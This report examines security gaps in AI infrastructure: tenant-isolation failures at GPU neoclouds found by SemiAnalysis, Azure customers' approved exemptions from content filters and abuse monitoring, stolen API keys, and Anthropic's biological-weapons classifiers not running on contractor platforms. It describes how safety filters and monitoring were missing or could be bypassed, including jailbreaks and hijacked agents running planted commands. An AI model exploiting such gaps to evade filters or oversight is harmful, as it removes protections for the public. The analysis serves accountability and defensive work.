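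Many of the machines may not belong to companies. SentinelOne observed that its host counts looked residential, while the machines that stayed online behaved more like cloud services. A hobbyist who leaves Ollama open at home has a security problem but probably hasn't promised anyone anything. To count broken safety claims, a researcher would have to find out who runs each endpoint, whose data it holds and what the operator told those people.

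## Separation between customers at rented AI data centres

A scan of the public internet can find a database that is open to everyone, but checking whether one data centre customer can reach another's machines requires a customer's login. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies renting out AI hardware, used such logins to test 25 of these companies between April and July 2026.

Most of these companies are neoclouds, cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from neoclouds. A customer, or tenant, usually rents a cluster, which is a group of GPU servers joined by a fast network. Other tenants may use the same network, storage and monitoring systems, and sometimes the same server, so tenant isolation has to hold in all of them.

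### How SemiAnalysis tested the providers

Providers supplied 32 clusters for SemiAnalysis to rate. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) explain in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that many of the checks were simple. The testers compared each program's version with the oldest version that fixed the publicly known flaws, and checked the provider's configuration for mistakes. They also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't see. They invented no new attacks, and some of the flaws had been public for over three years.

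At some providers the testers could see information about other tenants, and at some they could read other tenants' data. The exposed tenants included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, the testers used two accounts they owned to show that one tenant could run commands on another's systems.

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and how to fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. No deadline expired. In each case SemiAnalysis either verified the fix or received written confirmation of it, but Nanos and colleagues don't say how many fixes were verified. That number matters because a written confirmation is only another safety claim. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis told the provider's investors and its current and prospective customers about the faults, a degree of commercial pressure that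 few outside researchers can apply.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the results. It reserves part of each ratings article for paying subscribers, and it sells market data and consulting. Most of the providers in the security article are unnamed, so a reader who rents from a neocloud can't look up that provider's results. The published ratings aren't a substitute, because security is only one of the ten categories behind each rating, according to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*.

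The public text gives no failure rate for any of the faults. It reports that one appeared at "multiple providers" and another on "at least one" machine. Hedgehog, a networking vendor, wrote that SemiAnalysis had found across 32 clusters that somebody always makes a mistake. That may be true, but Nanos and colleagues did not publish the numbers needed to show it. Results from one cluster may not apply to the same provider's other machines. Microsoft's Azure, for example, got very different results in two environments.

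The findings have some outside support. In an earlier article, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) named two providers, FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam and Ori in London, whose network settings had let the testers see every other customer's machines in late 2025. After publication, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the sentence about the visible machines, saying that the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had since fixed the settings. The team got the month of the test corrected but apparently did not deny that the machines had been visible.

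### A private screen in front of shared data

One provider gave each tenant a dashboard that charted the state of its machines. The provider stored all tenants' measurements in one system, and the dashboard used a key to fetch them.

SemiAnalysis's dashboard at first showed its own four machines and one belonging to another tenant. SemiAnalysis reported this, then investigated further and found that the provider now separated tenants' data, but only on the dashboards. The key used by SemiAnalysis's own dashboard could read every tenant's measurements and logs.

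A reviewer who logged in as two different tenants and compared their screens would have seen nothing wrong. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to use the first tenant's key to request the second tenant's data from the underlying system, and check that the system refused. The fix is to give each tenant a key that the system itself restricts to that tenant's data, so that a mistake in the screen's settings would do little harm.

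Nanos and colleagues could see how busy each GPU was, the names of projects, the number of requests that AI services were handling, and the customers of companies that resold the machines. They don't list prompts or stored files among the things they could see. One tenant was the intelligence agency of the country where the test took place, and project names and activity levels could tell an outsider a good deal about such an agency's work.

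### Machines in two partitions at once

The servers in a cluster exchange data over a private network, often of a type called InfiniBand. According to Oracle, which rents out clusters of this kind, InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers whose users might share a machine but weren't expected to attack each other. Cloud providers can't assume their customers won't attack each other, especially when customers have full control of the servers they rent.

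InfiniBand separates tenants with partitions, which are groups of machines that may exchange data. A machine can be a full or limited member, and two machines in the same partition can communicate only if at least one is a full member, according to the security guide from NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment. Every machine also belongs to a default partition, which the network's controller uses to manage it. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to make tenants' machines limited members of the default partition, so that they can communicate with the controller, which is a full member, but not with each other.

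At one provider, SemiAnalysis's four machines were correctly set up as full members of a private partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. An auditor who checked only whether the tenant had its own partition, and whether the right machines were in it, would have missed the problem.

Under the membership rule, a full member can communicate with limited members, so one tenant's machines can be set up exactly as NVIDIA recommends and still be reachable from another tenant's machine that the provider has set up wrongly. A tenant can't rule this out by checking its own settings.

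The testers found 80 machines on the network, but couldn't get their own four to pass a connection test with one another. They don't report reading anything from the 80 or say whose they were. According to NVIDIA's guide, partitions don't apply to the packets that manage the network, so some of the machines might have been visible even with the right settings. The full membership is therefore better evidence of a fault than the count of 80. When the testers asked about a different missing protection on the same cluster, the provider replied that it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing its usual preparations. Ordinary customers may never have had this problem, though the provider may rush their machines too.

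At another provider, the default partition was still active alongside a new private one, and the testers could see 532 names of machines and other endpoints, including those of other customers. They stopped the test there and told the provider what to change.

Oracle uses the arrangement NVIDIA recommends, and both the network card and the switch it connects to enforce the partitions. Oracle also regularly compares its records of who should be in each partition with the network controller's settings, which would catch any that had drifted. NVIDIA acknowledges that operators underuse its isolation features, because fewer people understand InfiniBand than ordinary networks. It now offers preset security profiles and a tool that checks settings and logs for mistakes. To confirm that isolation is enforced, an operator should also try to connect from one tenant's machine to another's.

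### When a container failed inside a virtual machine

Layered protection can limit the damage from mistakes like these. Providers often run each tenant's programs in a container, which keeps them apart from other programs, although they all share the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Some providers rely on containers alone, while others put every container inside a virtual machine.

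In 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its container software that let a program escape from its container. SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that multiple providers hadn't installed the fix. At these providers, a test program escaped and took full control of the virtual machine around it, but reached nothing beyond that. If the container had been the only barrier on a shared server, the program could have attacked other tenants.

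The testers did not attack the virtual machine itself, so they learned only that it confined this particular flaw, and it might not have stopped a determined intruder. Elsewhere in their article, Nanos and colleagues list escapes from virtual machines among their findings, without describing them, and they class a virtual machine as risky too when it is the only thing separating two tenants.

The second barrier, the virtual machine, also helps only if the tenants are in separate virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for data-centre operators, requires each virtual machine that runs tenants' work to belong to exactly one tenant. If two tenants had containers in the same virtual machine, an escape from one container would reach the other tenant without breaching the virtual machine.

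### Who was responsible

The worst case in the tests involved a chain of companies. The provider used Kubernetes, a program that decides which machine runs which task, and used software from a company called vCluster to give each tenant a separate Kubernetes control system. The tenants still shared the underlying machines. All the software was at least two years out of date, and the provider wasn't properly enforcing the rules meant to block traffic between tenants. Together, these weaknesses let the testers use one of their accounts to run commands on the other. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

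vCluster replied that the provider had ignored its advice. In vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the company points out that its documentation tells operators to give each tenant private machines whenever they need strong isolation. Sharing machines is meant for departments of one company, which mostly trust each other. SemiAnalysis agrees that the provider went against the documentation, and vCluster helped the provider to move to a safer design before the article came out.

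The reply is fair but omits that vCluster made the private-machine option generally available only in August 2025. A provider running software over two years old would have had to upgrade before it could follow the advice, which may not have existed when it built the system. SemiAnalysis's own security checklist was also vague. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis asked for "vCluster or similar isolation", and vCluster (2026) advertised that providers who built on its product would arrive at an evaluation with "the hardest security criterion already met". This provider had built on vCluster, and its system was still badly exposed. SemiAnalysis now asks specifically for private machines, which is a better test because knowing which product a provider uses isn't enough to tell how it is configured.

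NVIDIA had supplied a fix for the container flaw, and the providers were at fault for not installing it. One of NVIDIA's defaults is harder to defend. Many neoclouds enforce the firewall and the separation between tenants with BlueField, an NVIDIA network card that has its own processor. By default, the card trusts whoever administers the server it is plugged into. That makes sense when a company uses its own servers, but a neocloud often rents out a whole server and makes the tenant its administrator, so the card trusts the person it is supposed to restrict. SemiAnalysis checked a handful of providers for this and found at least one server where the tenant had a path to the card. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode, but the operator has to choose it, much as AWS's customers had to switch off the old metadata service themselves after the Capital One breach.

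Another tenant on the badly configured vCluster system was a prominent inference seller, a company that runs AI models on rented GPUs and sells access to them, in this case both directly and through OpenRouter. According to Nanos and colleagues, any tenant of the data centre could have exploited the weaknesses to read the prompts people sent to this seller. An intruder might also have changed the answers. Changed answers would be especially dangerous for programmers who let an AI agent run commands without approval, because the agent could have run the intruder's commands on their computers. Nobody has reported that this happened.

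The users could hardly have protected themselves, because they had chosen a model and perhaps a seller, but not the data centre or the software that separated its tenants. The seller, however, could have rented machines that it didn't share with anyone, or opened a second account and tested the separation. Nanos and colleagues write that the leading AI labs rent whole machines without the provider's software, and generally give the provider only read access to their systems.

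Intruders have already moved along such chains. In October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted development machines for Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they used the cloud company to reach those machines the next day and obtained billing information and datasets. Notion, which makes workspace software, then announced that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers. In November, an intruder got into the inference seller NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, a free program that runs AI models. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the intruder could have watched users' requests on one server, even those in a confidential mode that is supposed to have hardware protection. Neither Fireworks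 nor NEAR AI has attributed its breach to a neighbouring tenant, but in both cases a weakness at one supplier put other companies' customers at risk.

Buyers can't assume that every provider divides responsibilities with its customers in the same way. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* makes the customer responsible for the operating system and GPU drivers, whereas SemiAnalysis marks providers down for out-of-date drivers. Both can be right, because some neoclouds rent out bare machines and others also manage the software. SemiAnalysis says one provider, Cirrascale, avoids any responsibility beyond the machine itself. Buyers may not be able to rely on security certificates either, because a provider's audit may not have covered its InfiniBand network.

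Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) quotes him as saying that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation. This is one buyer's opinion, posted on social media without details, but it agrees with what SemiAnalysis found. Wendell advised businesses to work out where their data goes and which supplier is responsible for what. That is difficult on a marketplace such as Vast.ai, which rents out other companies' GPUs. Buyers there generally learn where a data centre is but not who runs it (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, *Vast.ai*).

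## Safety filters that approved Azure customers can turn off

The data centre operators in the SemiAnalysis tests omitted protections by mistake. On Azure, a protection can also be missing because a customer asked to remove it and Microsoft agreed. Microsoft describes this process openly, including the application forms, but people who use the customer's product usually can't tell whether a protection has been removed.

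### Who runs the filter

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform is the model and the machinery that runs it. The application is the software that sends requests to the model, such as a chatbot. Usage covers the people who work with the application, their training and their access rights. The platform needs a safety system that filters harmful requests and answers. The application needs its own safety system, which inspects the instructions and data sent to the model and the application's connections to other software.

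Who runs these systems depends on what the customer buys. A customer can rent bare machines and bring its own model (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), build an application on a model that Microsoft hosts (platform as a service, or PaaS), or buy a finished product such as Copilot (software as a service, or SaaS). The table combines information from Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* and *AI security and Zero Trust*.

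| What the customer buys | Filter on the model | Safety system in the application | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines (IaaS) | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| A hosted model (PaaS) | Microsoft runs it, customer adjusts it | Customer | Customer |
| A finished product (SaaS) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Mostly customer |

Microsoft has to keep the filter on a hosted model working, and the customer decides how much it blocks. This shared responsibility is hard to fit into CoSAI's rule that exactly one party should be accountable for each component. An Azure customer can weaken the filter from a settings page, whereas a Copilot customer who deliberately gets around the safety filters breaks Microsoft's terms.

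### What customers can change

Azure's filter grades each request and answer as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it blocks medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can set the filter to block low-severity content as well, or to block only high. Any customer can also switch off a separate detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules.

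Customers need approval to turn the four main filters partly or fully off, or to use the "annotate only" setting, which labels harmful content but lets it through.

Abuse monitoring is a separate system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Microsoft usually has an AI model review a sample of the flagged material, and employees may read some of it when the automated review isn't confident enough. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and can suspend its access. A customer with a separate approval can stop Microsoft from storing its prompts for this purpose and from having employees read them. Microsoft may still run the automated review, which doesn't store prompts, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

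| Setting | Approval needed | What the main filters block | Storage and human review for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | Medium and high | Possible |
| Threshold at high | No | High only | Possible |
| Annotate only | Yes | Nothing, but they label content | Possible |
| Filters fully off | Yes | Nothing | Possible |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Yes, on a separate form | Whatever the customer's filter setting blocks | None |

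A customer can apply for both approvals. When both are in full effect, the main filters block nothing and no Microsoft employee reads the prompts afterwards. The remaining safeguards are the model's training, any optional detectors the customer has left on, and whatever automated review Microsoft still runs.

Customers can also weaken the filter by accident. In June 2026, Microsoft labelled the "High" threshold "most restrictive" in a table where it also explained that this threshold flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's set-up guide advises customers to "start restrictive, then relax" by beginning with higher thresholds and adjusting downward. A customer who followed this advice would start with the weakest setting available without approval.

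Even if a deployment's filter is set correctly, it may not apply to a given request. A developer can name a different filter configuration in the request, which overrides the deployment's. An agent, meaning a model that can use other software, can also have its own configuration, which fully replaces the model's. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent's filter checks the user's questions and the final answers for violence but doesn't check anything the agent exchanges with its tools. An auditor who looked only at the deployment's settings would miss both overrides.

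Requests can also go through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application still receives the ordinary success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message inside the response. Microsoft tells developers to check for this message but gives no figure for how often it appears. The filter's settings don't show this exception.

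### A history tutor with "built-in safety"

Suppose a developer builds a history tutor on a model from Azure, and pupils complain that it won't discuss the Holocaust. Microsoft's severity scale rates historical references as medium violence even in text that doesn't endorse genocide, so the default filter can block ordinary homework. The developer therefore sets the violence threshold to high, which requires no approval.

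The tutor can now discuss the Holocaust. But Microsoft also rates instructions for attacking a person as medium violence, so the filter no longer blocks those either, though the model may still refuse to give them. A reseller then sells the tutor to schools with a promise of "built-in safety", and neither teachers nor pupils can see the filter setting.

Microsoft's claim is true, since it offered a filter with a stated default that customers can change. The developer's claim is also true if the developer told the reseller only that the tutor uses Azure's content filter. The reseller's claim is literally true, because a filter is built in, but misleading, because a school would reasonably expect a safety filter for children to block instructions for violence. If the reseller had promised Microsoft's default protection, its claim would be false.

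The reseller is responsible for the promise because it could have asked about the setting before promising anything. The developer is responsible for the setting and should have told the reseller about it. Microsoft is less to blame, but its scale gives a history lesson and instructions for an attack the same grade. The customer chose the setting, but Microsoft had made it difficult to choose safely, as Amazon had with its default in the Capital One case.

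The school can't easily test the promise. Microsoft suggests that developers send a prompt that should trigger the filter and check for a code showing that it did. A teacher sees only the tutor's reply, and a refusal could come from the model instead of the filter. The filter would also block a high-severity prompt under either threshold, so that test would show that a filter was running but not whether the developer had weakened it.

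### Why some customers need exceptions

On a Microsoft support forum, Müller (2025) described software that transcribes psychiatry sessions for licensed clinicians. The patients had consented, but Azure's self-harm filter blocked material that the clinicians had to document, such as suicidal thoughts. Müller had asked Microsoft for an exception but had seen no change.

Lawyers are more concerned about abuse monitoring, because they have to keep their clients' information confidential. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns that human moderators may read the logs AI providers keep for this purpose, and considers systems with those logs disabled generally more appropriate. Microsoft also accepts that some customers have no right to let it store and read their data. Security analysts, by contrast, may need a model to examine the threats and jailbreak prompts that the filters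 are meant to stop.

These needs don't justify exempting a whole profession. Microsoft requires customers of its own healthcare agent service to turn on the hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and jailbreak filters when they connect an Azure OpenAI model. A clinician's private transcription tool and a chatbot that talks to patients carry different risks, so it makes sense to approve exemptions for individual uses.

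Microsoft asks about the intended use, but it offers both approvals only to customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on the same support forum, describes a startup that handles sensitive data. The startup had already loosened its filter as far as it could without approval, but the filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk. Microsoft rejected the startup's application with the reason "Unmanaged", and added that it wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer.

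This is one applicant's account, but it is consistent with Microsoft's published rules. An account team may know a customer well enough to judge whether to trust it with an unfiltered model. But the rule excludes small companies that have good reasons to turn off the filters, while large companies with weaker reasons can have their cases considered.

### What Microsoft publishes about its approvals

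Microsoft tells applicants to expect a reply within 5 to 10 business days. It limits approved customers to the use they registered and says it "might" ask them to verify their information again. Its documentation on the approvals doesn't give the number granted, a fixed expiry date, or the results of any audit of how customers use their approvals.

Without these figures, an outsider can't estimate how much of Azure's AI traffic runs unfiltered. The number of approvals alone wouldn't be enough, because managed customers probably include many of Azure's largest customers. For example, if only 1% of customers had their filters off, they could still send 30% of the requests.

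Approved customers can check in their Azure portal whether Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. If it has, a property called "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false". An auditor could ask the customer to show this property, but someone using the customer's chatbot can't see it. The property also doesn't show whether the content filters are on.

Microsoft could publish the number of approvals for each type of use, the share of requests that run without filters, and how many approvals it has reviewed or withdrawn, all without naming exempt customers. There are good reasons to keep the names private, since a public list would tell thieves whose keys to steal and could reveal that a hospital or law firm was working on something sensitive. Totals wouldn't be specific enough for schools and patients, who would need the company selling them a product to state which filters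 it uses and at what threshold.

### How Amazon Bedrock differs

For Bedrock, AWS relies on the models' own safety mechanisms and describes extra filters on requests as something customers can add. Azure customers, by contrast, start with Microsoft's filter and may loosen it.

The exemptions in AWS's abuse-detection rules concern storage. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, but eligible customers can ask their account team for zero retention. AWS gives no end date for that exemption, but the exemption for Claude Fable 5 traffic expires at the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let the exempted customers supply the storage and control the encryption keys. If a customer has no exemption, AWS staff may read the Fable traffic that the classifiers flag.

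Microsoft offers no such end date, but AWS's rules don't give the number of exempt customers either. AWS also stated in April 2026, in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, that Bedrock in general didn't store customers' inputs or outputs. By November, this was no longer true for the models with retention rules.

The model's developer, as well as the cloud provider, can grant exemptions. AWS notes that some developers allow exceptions to parts of their use policies, and Anthropic lets some trusted users work without certain classifiers. A buyer would have to ask both the developer and the cloud provider about exemptions.

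### Stolen keys

Azure's filter settings apply to the customer's deployment, so anyone who calls it with a working key gets the same filtering as the customer. This means that someone who steals an exempt customer's key also gets the exemption.

Suppose a thief sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter normally blocks 99% of them. Ten would reach the model with an ordinary customer's key, but all 1,000 would with an exempt customer's key, making the exempt key a hundred times as useful to the thief. If the filter blocked only 90%, the exempt key would be ten times as useful. Improving the filter therefore makes exempt keys more attractive to steal. If the customer has also modified its abuse monitoring, Microsoft won't have stored the prompts for human review, and investigators may have to depend on the customer's own logs.

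In October 2026, attackers stole many of the keys that software uses to call AI models. Developers often store these keys on the platforms where they build and run their software. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents that month, and added three more in early November. The attackers searched for the stored keys. One of the nine platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would shut down because of its breach.

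Read and McCarthy of Wiz traced two companies' Bedrock keys to one of these breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both keys from a residential internet address. For the next few days the keys received only light traffic, apparently from a program checking that they still worked. Then, over 30 hours, an attacker made about 800,000 calls with one of them, and about 90% succeeded. If the key's owner had known about the theft, it could have prevented these calls by cancelling the key beforehand.

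Keys can also leak through companies further along the supply chain. Fireworks, one of the nine platforms, held transcripts of AI chats from Notion. Notion reported in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. It advised those customers, who may never have heard of Fireworks, to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into a chat.

The October thieves seem mostly to have wanted cheap access to powerful models. Read and McCarthy describe a market in which brokers resell stolen access, and two of the platforms blamed distillation (training one model on another's answers). The breaches are good evidence that keys leak and that thieves use them quickly, but not that any stolen key belonged to an exempt customer or that anybody used one to get dangerous answers. Still, brokers have little reason to ask what their buyers want, and some buyers would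 probably pay more for a model without filters.

Providers could reduce this risk without ending the exemptions by restricting where an exempt customer's keys work. Before the theft, the owners had used the two keys heavily from the breached platform's own machines. Accepting the keys only from those machines would have blocked the test from the residential address, though not an attacker who was still inside the platform. Microsoft doesn't list the "additional requirements" it says approved customers must meet, but this restriction would be a sensible one.

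## Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and the traffic they did not cover

A single setting kept Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for about 50,000 people, apparently without anyone deciding to exempt them, whereas Microsoft decides which Azure customers may turn off its filters. The gap opened in May 2025, the same month Anthropic published a detailed argument that its safeguards were sufficient. It was still open in February 2026, when the company rated the remaining risk as very low.

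### Anthropic's argument in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. In 2025 the policy required them for any model that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes those safeguards and argues that they meet the policy's standard.

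Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers that check both requests and answers in real time. Other classifiers search the traffic for jailbreaks, and these can be slower and more powerful because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions about biological weapons. It hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked keys, and it can often adjust the classifiers within ten days to stop a new jailbreak.

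In arguing that this is enough, Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that worked once would be of little use, so the attacker would need a universal jailbreak, which is hard to find. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first question. Only four got past it on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic also expected to notice and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It estimated that a highly effective one would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

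Anthropic cautioned that nobody could yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe, and it interpreted the policy as requiring significant obstacles only on the most likely paths to harm. It also considered attackers who find or buy a private jailbreak, abuse an exemption, steal the model, or ask questions that look harmless. It did not list attackers whose jobs gave them access to the model without classifiers.

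The test results in the report apply only to requests that the classifiers screened. On 10,000 disguised biology prompts, for example, the version due for release blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat the period as similar to one with a universal jailbreak in circulation, though worse. It expected such periods to be rare, but the classifiers were out of action on the contractors' route every day for eleven months.

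Anthropic also promised a check that could have found the gap. It said it would list its deployed models across "surfaces", the products and routes through which people use them, and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response. It also said it would keep testing whether the safeguards worked consistently across products. The report doesn't include the list. Anthropic may have left the contractors' tools off it because they weren't products, or listed them without checking what ran there.

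The policy similarly required Anthropic to document how models running in a partner's environment, where the safeguards may differ, met the standard. In its entry on this requirement, Anthropic said only that it had done so internally and would not share the evidence, for reasons of confidentiality. Readers therefore couldn't tell which partners the evidence covered, or whether they included the companies that supplied contractors, though there are sensible reasons to keep a partner's security arrangements private.

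### Users whom Anthropic exempted deliberately

Anthropic exempts users from the real-time classifiers only if they have a business need. Staff first check manually that the organisation is legitimate, complies with Anthropic's policies and protects its information. In an October 2024 plan that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a protection that makes up for one the company has removed.

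The policy allowed these exemptions only if the replacement controls gave equivalent assurance. The controls include vetting, security requirements for the exempt organisations, continued monitoring of how they use the model, and checks for leaked keys. Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would win approval or steal an exempt customer's key. It did not say how many customers were exempt or what the monitoring had found, so outsiders know roughly as little about these customers as about Azure's approved ones.

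An attacker might also hijack an exempt customer's AI agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would help anyone much with a biological weapon. One of its reasons is that anybody who could reliably hijack other people's agents could already profit by making them do ordinary work for free, and no large scheme of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is a fair argument about hijacked agents, but it doesn't apply to stolen keys, because the thieves of October 2026 apparently took keys to get ordinary work done for free.

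### The route without filters

Anthropic uses outside companies whose contractors talk to its models and judge the answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms these contractors used. The gap began in May 2025, when the company first released models with those safeguards, and ended in April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could type whatever they liked instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

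Anthropic's own staff had to approve a customer's exemption from the classifiers, but vendors decided which contractors got the same access. Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to be the first of the company's two chemical and biological threat models, which covers individuals and small groups with limited resources. In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, who attacks the model with dangerous prompts.

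The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers might have detected reached a reviewer. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay for software developers, describes the flag as intended for internal testing. The Next Web and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describe it as intended for internal use, a broader category that could include ordinary staff work.

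It is unclear whether the classifiers ran. The Next Web reports that they did not, but it quotes Anthropic referring to flagged traffic that "was not recorded". The classifiers may have processed the messages while the system discarded their results, or they may never have processed them. Contractors could get the same answers either way. But if the system was discarding results, an engineer who checked only whether the classifiers were running would have found that they were.

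None of these accounts explains how Anthropic found the gap. The essay for developers says that failures of this kind usually came to light through an unrelated problem, but it doesn't name one in this case. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, and were using models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks these models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers. Both problems involved the same platforms and ended in the same month, so Anthropic may have noticed the missing filters while investigating the stolen key, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

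Anthropic cut off the stolen key within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached customer data or the models' weights. That assurance doesn't address the missing filters, which were a danger to the public rather than to customers' data. The incident also gives more reason to worry about the missing filters, because if a few contractors would exploit a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to have, Anthropic couldn't rely on all 50,000 to stick to their assigned tasks.

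### Which safeguards still worked

Losing one safeguard should matter less when there are others. The table lists the safeguards Anthropic described in 2025. Its right-hand column combines published accounts of the gap with inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | On the contractors' route |
|---|---|
| Claude's training to refuse | Probably still worked |
| Real-time classifiers | Blocked nothing |
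| Review of flagged traffic | Received no flags |
| Vetting of exempt users by Anthropic | Left to vendors, many with weak screening |
| Rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Little help, since nobody needed to trick the classifiers |
| Watch for leaked keys and jailbreaks | Useful only if somebody sold or discussed the access |
| Rapid repair | Could not start until Anthropic knew of the gap |

Claude's refusals were probably the only safeguard that could still stop an answer. Even this is uncertain, because contractors often work with models that are still in training, and the accounts don't include which versions these contractors used.

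Most of the other safeguards had the same weakness. Anthropic had designed them to catch people who defeat the classifiers, and they depended on somebody noticing a jailbreak. If a contractor had asked a dangerous question in plain words, there would have been no jailbreak to notice.

### What a search after the fact can establish

After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on the platforms during the affected period for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

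The search provides real evidence, because it would very probably have found a contractor who had spent weeks openly asking how to grow and spread a pathogen. A search of this kind can even be more thorough than the filter it replaces, because Sonnet 5 did not have to work as fast as a real-time classifier. But the search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the conversations, and it could not have covered customers whose prompts the company doesn't store.

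The search also covered only what people typed, whereas the real-time classifiers are supposed to check answers as well. It could therefore have missed harmless-looking questions that drew out dangerous answers, which is one of the attacks Anthropic considered in 2025. The accounts give no miss rate for Sonnet 5 on this task, so finding none doesn't put an upper limit on how many there were.

The red-teaming transcripts are the biggest problem. Staff read 30 of the 378. If an attacker had written 34 of the 378, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all 34 about one time in twenty. An attacker would also be hardest to spot in these transcripts, because red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic itself had said that an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer. A small team could have read all 378 in a few days, although a reader can't always tell a red-teamer's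 motive from the transcript.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. This follows from its assumption that an attacker needs dozens of answers over a long period. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months. Usage was surely uneven, but many contractors must have had far more than a few dozen exchanges, and they could have spread their questions over many short conversations. Anthropic argues on similar grounds for storing customers' data for 30 days, since some dangerous projects are visible only across many requests. It is unclear from the accounts whether Anthropic looked at each contractor's conversations together.

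The assumption could also be wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single good answer could help a lot. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about this and left short interactions out of its main analysis.

Even a perfect search could not have retracted a dangerous answer that Claude had already given. Someone who received one in May 2025 would have had it for nearly a year before Anthropic searched.

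### A higher risk estimate and less confidence

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups get known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors' route had no working classifiers, and Anthropic had not vetted the people using it.

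According to The Next Web, Anthropic changed that rating from very low to low in August because the February report had overlooked the contractors' platforms. The size of the change is hard to judge because Anthropic has no strict public definition of either term. The change also seems to conflict with the company's view that the gap very probably did no harm. The most likely explanation is that the search concerned one gap, while the rating has to allow for others. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

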